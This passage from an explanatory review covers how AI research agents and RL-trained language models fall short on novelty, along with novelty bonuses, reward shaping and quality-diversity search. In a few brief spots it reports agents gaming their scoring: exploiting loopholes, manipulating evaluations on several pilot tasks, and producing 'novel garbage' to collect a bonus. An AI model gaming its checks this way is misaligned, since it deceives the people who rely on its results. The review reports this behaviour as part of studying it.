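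Most of the gains came from routine adjustments, such as enlarging the network or changing the learning rate, which controls how fast the network changes during training. The agents had varied ideas early on, but an agent that found something helpful in the first hour often spent the rest of the run tuning settings around it, which Zhong and colleagues call *exploration collapse*. The agents were also poor judges of novelty. Claude repeatedly described a long-standing method of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough.

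The researchers then added three sets of instructions. The first cast the agent as a "crazy research scientist" who despised tuning and wanted ground-breaking ideas. The second covered running experiments efficiently, and the third was an hourly checklist for the agent to review whether it was being creative or just adjusting settings. Opus's average gain rose from 10.4 to 20.1 per cent, and the average gain of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 4.4 to 8.1 per cent. With these instructions, Opus did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, but Codex did better on only 12.

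The clearest change came on a task about predicting the flow of electricity through a grid. By default, Opus cut the error by 64 per cent. With the instructions, it cut the error by 91 per cent by training the network directly on physical laws, which alone determine how wrong a prediction is.

The main comparison introduced all three sets of instructions together, so some of the gain may come from keeping the chips busy rather than from bolder ideas. Even so, the scoring measure never changed, so the agents could have scored higher on it than they did by default.

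### Questions without a score

Some research has no score to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a prediction model is receiving data unlike the data it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

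The agents handled the engineering without help, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents had trouble choosing between hypotheses. Each agent started with its most ambitious one, tested it on small or artificial datasets, dropped it when the test failed, and moved on to a safer one, so the agents ended up with their least interesting work. If such a test detects a real effect only half the time, an agent that gives up after one failure discards half of its good ideas.

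The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore and stopped after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline, and then wrote a paper arguing that no solution existed. Both finished with more than half of the language-model budget unspent. They behaved as if their time were nearly over, whereas an optimal searcher accepts more failures when it has more time left.

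Automated reviewers had repeatedly rejected the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same weaknesses, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The sample was tiny, with only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or became stuck on early conclusions.

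Stronger models have similar weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas and settled for first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

### New mathematics

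The mathematics that AI produced in autumn 2026 is harder to describe as a recombination of known techniques. The invariant subspace problem asked whether every operator of a certain kind, acting on a space with infinitely many dimensions, must map some smaller part of that space into itself. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found an operator for which no such part exists, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges someone must walk along to get between two corners of a many-dimensional shape. Sophie Huiberts (2026) describes it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!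 And strongly poly LP!*

A proof checker accepts any correct proof, however unfamiliar, so it doesn't penalise novelty as Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers do. That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' tasks were also scored automatically. In those tasks, however, known techniques earned a good score. On an open problem, standard methods had already failed and partial progress with them earns nothing, so any answer that the checker accepts has to contain something new. The checker also leaves far less room for the kind of shortcut that Gemini found.

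When checking is easy and reliable, there is also no need to guess in advance which idea will work. A laboratory can try thousands of unlikely arguments and keep the one that passes, as Weitzman's searcher would if opening each box cost almost nothing. This approach also makes the record hard to interpret, because the successes become public but nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the models failed to solve.

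The companies used stronger models than Tang and Yang or Li and colleagues did, so greater ability could explain much of the difference. People had also posed both problems long before, so the proofs fit Tang and Yang's finding that AI contributes new methods much more often than new questions.

### Similar answers from different models

If models trained in similar ways have similar ideas, running more of them may add little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to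 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to using answers to unrelated requests as the comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. They measured the similarity of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect remains under the stricter comparison, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

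The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the original answers by content, 90.2 per cent mentioned a river and only 3.3 per cent weaving. So the answers varied little, but the description of two groups was wrong. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested with newer models. At least one version of Jiang and colleagues' paper is more cautious than the wording Schaeffer and colleagues criticise, and refers only to two regions that stand out in the plot.

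Neither group could compare the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since antiquity, so people might also choose it most of the time if asked for one metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but gave up on the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also found that asking for a poet's startling imagery, or for something other than the obvious choice, reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

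### Telling the causes apart

A discovery process may produce few novel results because it fails at any of several stages. *NOVA* (2026) models AI discovery as a loop in which a model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the model then trains on those. The model may never generate the valuable idea, the verifier may reject a valid idea or accept an invalid one, or retraining may make the model lose abilities it had. A shortage of new results doesn't by itself show which of these happened.

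One possible cause is the objective. Li and colleagues' agents pursued scores that gave no credit for novelty, and more of them found loopholes than new methods. Before Zhong and colleagues tightened their procedures, agents manipulated the evaluation on 5 of 12 pilot tasks. But the objective can't be the only cause, because Tang and Yang asked for novelty and still got a narrow set of ideas. A request in a prompt is weaker than a reward during training, and none of these experiments trained a model to seek novelty. One of Tang and Yang's designs held tournaments with novelty as a criterion. Its ideas scored 0.563 for breadth, slightly above the 0.546 from asking a model once but still below the human figure. If the models judging such a tournament mistake standard techniques for breakthroughs, as Zhong and colleagues' agents did, the tournament will select the wrong ideas.

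The *training data* could also be responsible. Models learn to continue text in likely ways, and most of them learn from much the same text. This would explain the overlap between models, but so would shared methods of later training, or models learning from one another's output. Jiang and colleagues say that the causes are unclear because companies keep their training details private. None of these experiments trained comparable models on different data to test this explanation. The data was not an absolute limit, though, since extra instructions led the same trained models to produce better ideas than they did by default.

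A figure for how often AI has new ideas means little without the definition of novelty behind it. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) splits an idea into claims and rates how fully earlier papers cover each one. A language model then classifies the idea as novel unless one earlier paper has both the same core problem and the same core approach. By that test, a new combination of methods for an old problem can count as novel. Li and colleagues' reviewers required an idea to go clearly beyond established approaches, so many combinations that pass the first test would fail theirs. Measures based on embeddings have a different weakness, because answers with different ideas can have similar embeddings, and a model's uniform style may make its texts look even more alike.

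The last candidate is the *budget*. A short deadline favours known techniques even for a perfect optimiser, and most of the scored runs lasted 12 hours or less. But Kirgis and colleagues' agents had days, and two of the three left most of their money unspent. More time may help an agent that already has a good direction. With the extra instructions, Codex spent three days on a harder version of the electricity task and reached a nearly perfect solution, but that was a single run.

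Separating these causes would take an experiment that changes one at a time and has people do the same tasks under the same limits. The closest to this is the comparison of agents with and without extra instructions, which kept the model, score and time limit fixed. It found that a large part of the shortfall came from how the agents used what they had.

### Scientists who choose questions for the AI

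AI could also reduce novelty in research that people direct themselves. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans mathematically models AI that is good at interpolating, or filling the gaps between things people already know. In the model, such AI makes work inside established areas easier, so scientists do more of it.

The results are less obvious when the people who apply research, such as doctors or engineers, use the AI. If it can fill only tiny gaps in knowledge, scientists ignore it. If it is moderately capable, a discovery is most useful when it lies close enough to existing knowledge for the AI to connect the two, so scientists choose less ambitious questions. Scientists clearly gain from choosing questions further from existing knowledge only when the AI can bridge wide gaps. Improving AI can therefore make research less novel before it makes it more novel.

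In this model every scientist chooses the question whose answer will be most useful, and nobody dislikes novelty. The model can't show which range current systems fall into, and this may vary between fields. AI that settles open problems in mathematics may only be able to fill small gaps in biology, where checking an answer takes a laboratory and several months.

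## Adding novelty to the reward

A designer who controls a system's training can go beyond asking for novelty in a prompt and add it to the reward:

total reward = task reward − cost + β × novelty.

Novelty here is a number given by whichever measure of difference the designer picks. Its weight, β, is the amount of task reward, net of cost, that the designer would give up for one more unit of novelty. The extra term is called a *novelty bonus*. Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents have long used such bonuses because the task reward is often so rare that an agent moving at random may never find any.

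### How much a bonus changes

Take the earlier choice between a known option that pays 1 in every round and a novel one that pays 3 in every round with probability p and otherwise nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a single bonus of β for trying the novel option, the trial pays when

p > (1 − β)/21.

Without a bonus, the threshold is 4.8 per cent, as before. A bonus of 0.58 lowers it to 2 per cent, and a bonus of 1 lowers it to zero. At that point the system tries any option with any chance of success, and a worthless option ties with the known one. With a bonus above 1, the system will try an option it knows is worthless.

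At γ = 0.9, a trial with a 2 per cent chance of success loses 0.58 on average, and the bonus exactly covers that loss. Whether the bonus is justified depends on the designer's own discount factor and aims. A designer who uses 0.99 values the same trial at a gain of about 3, because the rounds after a success carry more weight, so the bonus corrects a system whose horizon is too short. For a designer who also uses 0.9 and cares only about payoffs, the bonus causes an average loss of 0.58 with no benefit in return.

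A flat novelty bonus is a crude correction because it is the same for every option, while the amount by which the system undervalues a trial depends on the chance of success, p. A success adds 2 to every later round, and the discounted weights of those rounds sum to 99 at the patient designer's γ of 0.99 but only 9 at the system's γ of 0.9. The designer therefore values a trial more highly than the system does by 2p × 90, or 180p. That is 3.6 for an option with a 2 per cent chance, 0.9 for one with a 0.5 per cent chance, and nothing for a worthless one. In this example, a bonus of 0.9 would lead the system to make almost exactly the same choices as the designer, but only if the system estimates p well.

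A bonus can also make up for pessimism. A system that estimates a 20 per cent chance as 3 per cent will still run the trial if the bonus is above 0.37. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) treats bonuses in general as corrections of this kind. Common learning algorithms leave out the value of information, and a bonus for new observations substitutes for it. A bonus that reflects this value poorly misleads the search.

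A one-off bonus does limited damage if the system eventually runs out of untried options. If there is always another worthless option to try for a bonus of 1.1, the system will keep trying new ones forever and get nothing from the task, although the known option would give a task reward of 1 each round. Whether this can happen depends on how the designer measures novelty.

### Four measures

The simplest measure of novelty counts visits. One version gives a reward of 1/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the system has been in that state before, so the reward is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second and 1/10 on the tenth. Counting doesn't work when the system never observes exactly the same thing twice. Two camera images of one corridor will differ in a few pixels, so every image counts as new.

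Another measure is *prediction error*. The system learns to predict its next observation, o, from its current one and its action, and the bonus is the squared size of the mistake:

novelty = |o − predicted o|².

This is surprise, in the terms used earlier, and researchers often call it a curiosity bonus.

*Random network distillation* replaces the forecast with an arbitrary task. The designer creates a neural network, f, with random weights that never change, and trains another network, g, to reproduce its output. The bonus is

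novelty = |f(o) − g(o)|².

The output of f means nothing, but g can match it only on observations similar to those it has trained on, so a large gap between their outputs indicates an unfamiliar observation.

*Learning progress* compares two versions of the forecasting model:

novelty = error before the latest update − error after it.

A learning-progress bonus rewards observations that improve the model's predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measure the improvement by comparing the logarithms of an older model's error and the current model's error. They train a small extra network to estimate the older model's typical error, because comparing single predictions gives an erratic signal that can be negative even when the model has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that their bonus is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

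### The noisy TV

Suppose the system gets a bonus equal to its squared prediction error and finds a screen that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its best forecast is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so it can watch the screen forever and get a bonus of 0.25 each time. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after an agent that stops exploring a maze to watch static.

The other measures stop rewarding the agent for watching this screen. Bonuses based on visit counts or random network distillation fade because the screen has only two pictures, which soon become familiar. A bonus for learning progress falls to zero once the forecast settles at 0.5, because further updates leave the error at 0.25.

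A screen that shows a new random picture each time is harder for an agent to ignore. No picture ever repeats, so a visit count gives the full bonus at every look, and random network distillation may keep giving a bonus for a long time. *CIG* (2026) tests agents on a version in which the agent decides when the picture changes but can't control what appears, so it can keep getting surprises without looking elsewhere.

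Hou and colleagues compared several bonuses on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could also choose an action that froze the car and returned random numbers.

| Bonus | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
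|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several forecasting models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered observations | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, for features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced the agent's exploration least when the bonus was learning progress, but three other bonuses led it to explore more in the version without noise. In the noisy version, learning progress's lead over disagreement was smaller than the spread between its own five runs. A designer who expects little randomness would do better with another bonus.

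Some methods estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it. In a test with images of handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues found that one such bonus took about 400 steps to stop rewarding random images, and until then it gave different amounts of reward for random and predictable images. Learning progress fell to zero for both kinds of image after about 150 steps.

The noisy TV does not always do much harm. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random number to the agent's observations in one room of a four-room maze. An agent with a random network distillation bonus spent two to four times as long in that room as an agent trained to reach a specified goal, but its success rate fell by 11 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent. In a maze this small, an agent can waste time in one room and still reach the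 goal.

Resisting noise is not enough either, because none of the four measures depends on whether the learning is useful for the agent's goal. Lidayan and colleagues point out that watching TV has no value of information if nothing on it helps the agent earn more, however much the agent learns. If the TV showed a long film instead of static, an agent rewarded for learning progress could watch until it had memorised every scene. The factory controller could likewise spend months working out how a pump's hum varies with the weather. It would get better at predicting the hum, but the pattern has nothing to do with cost.

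### Guiding the search without changing the goal

Extra rewards can cause unwanted behaviour even without randomness. In an early case, researchers taught a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress. They did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), its *potential*, such as its closeness to the goal. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra

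γφ(s′) − φ(s).

With γ close to 1, riding towards the goal earns a reward and riding away takes it back. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extras add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after φ(s₀) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. As long as the potentials are bounded, the extra rewards add up to −φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. They therefore change the value of every policy (every rule for choosing actions) by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that this technique, called *potential-based shaping*, is the only form of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, that preserves the best policy in every problem.

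A novelty bonus can take this form if the potential depends on what the system has already done, as Lidayan and colleagues show. In the two-option example, let the potential be 0 until the system tries the novel option and 1 from then on. With γ = 0.9, the trial earns an extra 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and every later round earns 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Discounted to the time of the trial, those deductions total 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, which cancels the bonus. A system that plans ahead will therefore still run the trial only if the chance of success is at least 4.8 per cent.

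The bonus can still affect a system that learns by trial and error, because the system receives the bonus at once and the deductions later. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping affects learning in the same way as raising or lowering the learner's starting estimates of the value of its actions. A novelty bonus of this kind works much like initial optimism about untried options, which experience then corrects.

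Shaping therefore can't lengthen a system's horizon. It preserves the ranking of policies under the system's own discount factor, so at γ = 0.9 the option with a 2 per cent chance is still not worth trying. Shaping suits a designer who thinks the objective already values the right things and only wants the system to find them faster. If the objective undervalues new options, the designer needs a bonus that changes the best policy, at the risk of changing it too much.

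Most novelty bonuses can change which policy is best, often without the designer intending it. Forbes (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, describes a way to convert them into bonuses that don't. The agent collects its bonuses as usual during an *episode*, such as one run through a maze, and at the last step the method subtracts them all, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains. The deduction has to make up for discounting, so at γ = 0.9 a bonus of 1 received 20 steps before the end becomes a deduction of about 8. In small grid worlds, the conversion stopped agents from settling on a worse policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee that the best policies stay the same covers only tasks divided into episodes. The guarantee also concerns only which policies are best, so an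 agent may still fail to find one.

Lidayan and colleagues prove a related result that does not need a deduction at the end. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls, a learner cannot settle permanently on behaviour that earns bonuses at the expense of the task. They convert a prediction-error bonus to this form to deal with the noisy TV.

### Fading weights, fixed shares and hard limits

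A bonus that changes the best policy does less lasting harm if it disappears once the system has learned what it needs. A bonus based on visit counts does this for each option separately. Suppose a myopic system receives a bonus of 5/(1 + N) for trying a worthless option that it has tried N times before. The bonus is 5 on the first trial, then 2.5, 1.67 and 1.25. On the fifth trial it is 1, the same as the known option's payoff. The system therefore loses about four rounds of output.

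The designer can also lower β on a schedule. This assumes that novelty stops being useful by a certain date, even if the system has learned little by then. If the world changed after β reached zero, the controller would be as vulnerable as March's organisation without new recruits. Lowering β may also fail to remove preferences the bonus taught, since Brown and Young's agents kept preferences they had learned early in training after their reward changed.

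Instead of assigning novelty a value, a designer can reserve a *fixed share* of rounds for it, such as one in ten. However badly the designer has misjudged the worth of novelty, the system then loses at most a tenth of the known option's payoff. But a fixed share gives exploration the same resources whether the untried options look good or bad. If each has a 2 per cent chance of success, the system needs 50 trials on average to find a good one, which takes 500 rounds at one in ten. A designer with a discount factor of 0.99 would rather try a new option every round until one worked.

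A *hard constraint* sets a limit that no amount of novelty can outweigh. The factory controller might look for the most unusual process that keeps the cost below £11 a unit. It would reject any process above that limit, however unusual, but would raise the cost from £8 to £10.99 for a process that was only slightly more unusual. Minimising cost while spending at most £1,000 a month on trials has the opposite bias, because the controller would run trials only to save money later.

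### Paying language models for unusual solutions

Developers now often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. Training can only reinforce solutions the model already produces, so the model may settle on a few reliable approaches.

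Researchers detect this narrowing with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary training raised pass@k when k was small but lowered it when k was large. The trained model was more likely to be right the first time, but if it failed, further attempts helped less.

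Their remedy measures novelty with the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes as it writes. They averaged these into one list, h, for each solution, and compared the eight solutions to the same problem:

novelty = hᵀM⁻¹h, where M = λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h₈h₈ᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few of the other solutions share. If every solution belonged to one of several entirely separate types, the formula would reduce to 1/(λ + N), where N is the number of solutions of that type. The bonus therefore extends visit counts to solutions that never repeat exactly.

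Tuyls and colleagues set β to 0.01, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Even this small value can have a large effect, because their training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the spread. If all eight solutions are wrong, only the bonuses differ, and the division makes those differences as large as the usual gap between right and wrong. This probably explains why giving a bonus in such groups hurt performance, which led the researchers to stop doing it. When all eight solutions are right, the same effect is useful because it encourages variety on problems the model has already mastered.

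On 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model trained with the bonus solved as many with 80 attempts as the ordinarily trained model with 256. The same measure can also choose which candidates to check when checking takes a lot of resources. Tuyls and colleagues generated 2,048 protein sequences per request and checked them until they found a plausible one. This took 6.7 checks on average when they picked the most novel candidates, against 240 when they picked at random. They judged plausibility by a structure-prediction program's confidence score, not by laboratory tests. This kind of selection didn't help the weakest language models or made their results worse.

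### Credit only for correct answers

Many recent methods pay for novelty only when the answer is correct. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give each correct solution a bonus of

novelty = 1 − similarity to the most similar other correct solution,

and give wrong ones nothing. They compare embeddings of the solutions, and the comparison covers recent correct solutions to the same problem as well as the current group. They add the bonus after GRPO has rescaled the rewards, so the weight means the same thing in every group.

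Like the filter that did badly in Gomes and colleagues' most deceptive mazes, this rule gives no credit to stepping stones, which here would be wrong answers that could lead to right ones. Hu and colleagues' method partly makes up for this. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, it picks the partial solution that the model wrote with the least uncertainty, and the model later continues from there.

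They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with different weights and averaged the results over six maths benchmarks. All four versions in the table include the restarts from partial solutions.

| Novelty weight | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

Ordinary GRPO scored 47.1 and 66.4 per cent. Wrong answers earned no bonus at any weight, so the damage at a weight of 5 must have come from favouring unusual correct solutions too strongly over ordinary ones. Hu and colleagues found the best weight by trying several, and it may not carry over. On another small model, the full method gained only 1 point on pass@1 and 2.6 on pass@16. The measure of novelty also mattered. When they rewarded new four-word sequences instead of new meanings, pass@16 fell from 73.2 to 68.2 per cent, perhaps because a model can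 earn that bonus by rephrasing the same solution.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, first used imitation to teach a model with 7 billion parameters to solve logic puzzles, and kept a frozen copy. They then rewarded the model for solving puzzles, with a bonus for correct solutions containing words to which the copy gave low probability. A solution's novelty score is the average surprise of its 100 most surprising words or word fragments, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave each one. Averaging over the whole solution would have hidden the differences between solutions, because they ran to about 25,000 fragments and most were predictable.

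They compared each score with those of the other correct solutions to the same puzzle, measured the difference in standard deviations, capped it at 2 in either direction and multiplied it by 0.1. The bonus therefore ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, and the most conventional correct solutions lose reward. The copy of the starting model never changes, so an approach that it scores as unusual keeps its bonus even after the trained model uses it routinely. This assumes that the starting model's usual approaches are the right baseline for measuring novelty.

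The reward training used only puzzles, but the researchers tested the model on 100 hard olympiad maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. It solved 23 before the reward training, 29 after training without the bonus and 36 after training with it. Training without the bonus made the model propose tentative hypotheses 70 per cent less often and backtrack 80 per cent less often. With the bonus, backtracking returned to its earlier level and hypotheses partly recovered.

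Part of the gain may be luck. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the model trained without it missed, but it missed 9 that the other solved. It got those 16 right in only 24 of 512 attempts, so another set of attempts could easily have given a different list. Only 3 of the 24 successful attempts contained the patterns of hypothesis and backtracking that were supposed to explain the gain. On the puzzles themselves, the version that did best at maths did worse on two of the four types and better on the other two. It solved 46 per cent of one type, against 79.5 per cent without the bonus.

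### Letting another model explore

A bonus can also damage abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added a random network distillation bonus, calculated from hidden states, to ordinary maths training. Solutions became more varied, but maths accuracy fell slightly, and scores on tests of general abilities, such as factual knowledge, fell modestly below those of the untrained model. The reward for correct maths didn't measure these general abilities, so training couldn't correct their decline. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus for wrong answers too, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage", a loophole like those that coding agents found in their scoring.

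Their method uses two copies of the model. The *explorer* trains with a reward for correctness plus a novelty bonus for correct answers. A filter then discards solutions that are wrong, unfinished or repetitive, and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem, up to 500 in total. The *student* learns to imitate those solutions and then trains with the correctness reward alone. Repeating the process from the trained student gave further gains, as did running several explorers at once. The table gives average pass@1 on five maths benchmarks.

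| Model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training with bonus | Explorer and student, one round | Explorers and student, several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.6% | 45.1% | 48.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6% | 62.2% | 64.7% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 29.6% | 29.2% | 32.2% | 34.8% |

Ordinary training for four times as long reached only 47.3 per cent on the smallest model, so the gains don't come from extra computation. Both the filter and the student's own training seem to matter, since leaving out either put the student slightly below ordinary training on one benchmark.

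This design gives the explorer 200 of the 300 training steps and the student 100, and it lowers the weight on novelty over time. Punjwani and Goldblum never varied the split, so we can't tell from their results whether two-thirds is the right share for the explorer. They did vary the weight, and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds worked better than keeping it at 0.5, which supports the assumption that novelty is worth more early on. A weight of about 0.5 produced the best student, but even a weight of 2, which clearly harmed the explorer, left the student better than the untrained model. Separating the two models therefore makes a badly chosen weight less harmful, but doesn't remove the need to choose one.

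These results are hard to reconcile with those of Hu and colleagues, who also trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths and found that a bonus given directly to the model improved it. The teams used different novelty measures, weights and training methods, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Hu and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their tests would not have detected a loss of general knowledge.

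### Training for the best of several attempts

A designer can also encourage variety without choosing a weight for it. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, 2026) note that variety bonuses need careful tuning against the task reward, and instead train a model for its best result in K attempts. A solution's credit is the expected amount by which it beats the best of K − 1 others, the same kind of quantity that sets the cut-off for Weitzman's boxes.

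When answers are either right or wrong, a right answer earns credit equal to the chance that all the other attempts fail. With K = 4 attempts, that chance is 0.1 per cent on a problem the model solves 90 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent on one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems where success is rare. The designer has to set K to the number of attempts users will make, which is easier to estimate than the value of a unit of novelty.

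Takashiro and colleagues improved pass@256 by 5.2 per cent on one model and 2.4 per cent on another, compared with an earlier method that pursued the same objective. Their method also beat ordinary GRPO. But their method doesn't reward a solution for being different, so if the model already solves a problem on nearly every attempt, a new way of solving it earns almost no reward.

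## Keeping an archive of different solutions

A designer doesn't need to know how much output novelty is worth if the search compares each solution only with others of its kind. It keeps the best solution of each kind in an archive, so an inefficient but unusual design survives until a better one of the same kind turns up. Researchers call such methods *quality-diversity* algorithms. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) define the goal of these algorithms as a collection of solutions that is as varied as possible and in which each member performs as well as possible.

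### MAP-Elites, step by step

The simplest of these methods is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described in full. The designer chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, then divides the range of each feature into bands. The bands form a grid of cells. The algorithm then does the following:

1. It generates some random solutions, measures the performance and features of each, and puts each in its cell. If several land in one cell, it keeps the best.
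2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes an altered copy of the solution there.
3. It measures the copy's performance and features, which determine the copy's cell.
4. If that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse, it stores the copy and discards any occupant. Otherwise it discards the copy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Cost can be one of the features instead of part of the score. Mouret and Clune give the example of a drug company that wants to know how a molecule's performance changes with its size and production cost.

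Suppose a firm is designing a shelf bracket. Performance is the load the bracket can hold, and the features are its cost and its weight. The algorithm starts with two random designs, A and B, and then makes five altered copies. (The figures are invented.)

| Design | Altered from | Cost | Weight | Load held | Load per £1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | £8 | 2.0 kg | 48 kg | 6.0 | Fills an empty cell |
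| B | – | £15 | 1.8 kg | 60 kg | 4.0 | Fills an empty cell |
| C | A | £8 | 1.9 kg | 52 kg | 6.5 | Replaces A |
| D | B | £24 | 0.9 kg | 36 kg | 1.5 | Fills an empty cell |
| E | C | £9 | 1.7 kg | 45 kg | 5.0 | Discarded, because C is stronger |
| F | D | £16 | 0.7 kg | 56 kg | 3.5 | Fills an empty cell |
| G | F | £9 | 0.6 kg | 72 kg | 8.0 | Fills an empty cell |

The grid then looks like this:

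| | Under £10 | £10 to £20 | Over £20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 kg | G, 72 kg | F, 56 kg | D, 36 kg |
| 1 kg or more | C, 52 kg | B, 60 kg | Empty |

The best cheap bracket, G, descends from the most expensive one. A *greedy* search, which alters only the best solution so far, would have missed this route if it ranked designs by load per pound. It would have moved from A to C and rejected D and F, which score far below C. A method that kept only the best trade-offs between cost and load would also have dropped D, since C is both cheaper and stronger. MAP-Elites kept D because its cell was empty, and D then had a one in three chance of being the next parent.

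Novelty helps only the first design in a cell. Another light bracket costing over £20 would have to hold more than 36 kg to enter the archive. The designer has not assigned a value to novelty, but the choice of cells has a similar effect. If the firm had ignored weight and divided cost only at £25, D would have shared a cell with B and lost to it.

### What the grid gains and loses

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect patterns in an eight-pixel image. The grid sorted networks by how much wiring they used and how far they divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs of each method, with the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites found a better best network than an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded only performance. Mouret and Clune think this is because the problem is deceptive. Most of the good networks had parents nearby in the grid, but the four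 lines of descent that the researchers traced back to the start crossed large parts of it.

In tests on simulated soft-bodied robots, the best robot from MAP-Elites was not significantly faster than the best from the other algorithms. MAP-Elites used the same number of evaluations as the others, spread over a grid of 16,384 cells. It found fast robots across a much wider range of shapes, but in the cells it filled, its robots were further from the best known for that cell than the other algorithms' robots were. Mouret and Clune called their results preliminary, and some of the robot runs had not finished.

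An archive can also be useful after the search ends. Mouret and Clune mention a robot that used its stored alternatives to recover from damage. In the bracket example, if G's material became unavailable, the firm would already have C. A greedy search would have left the firm with only one design.

### Competing with neighbours

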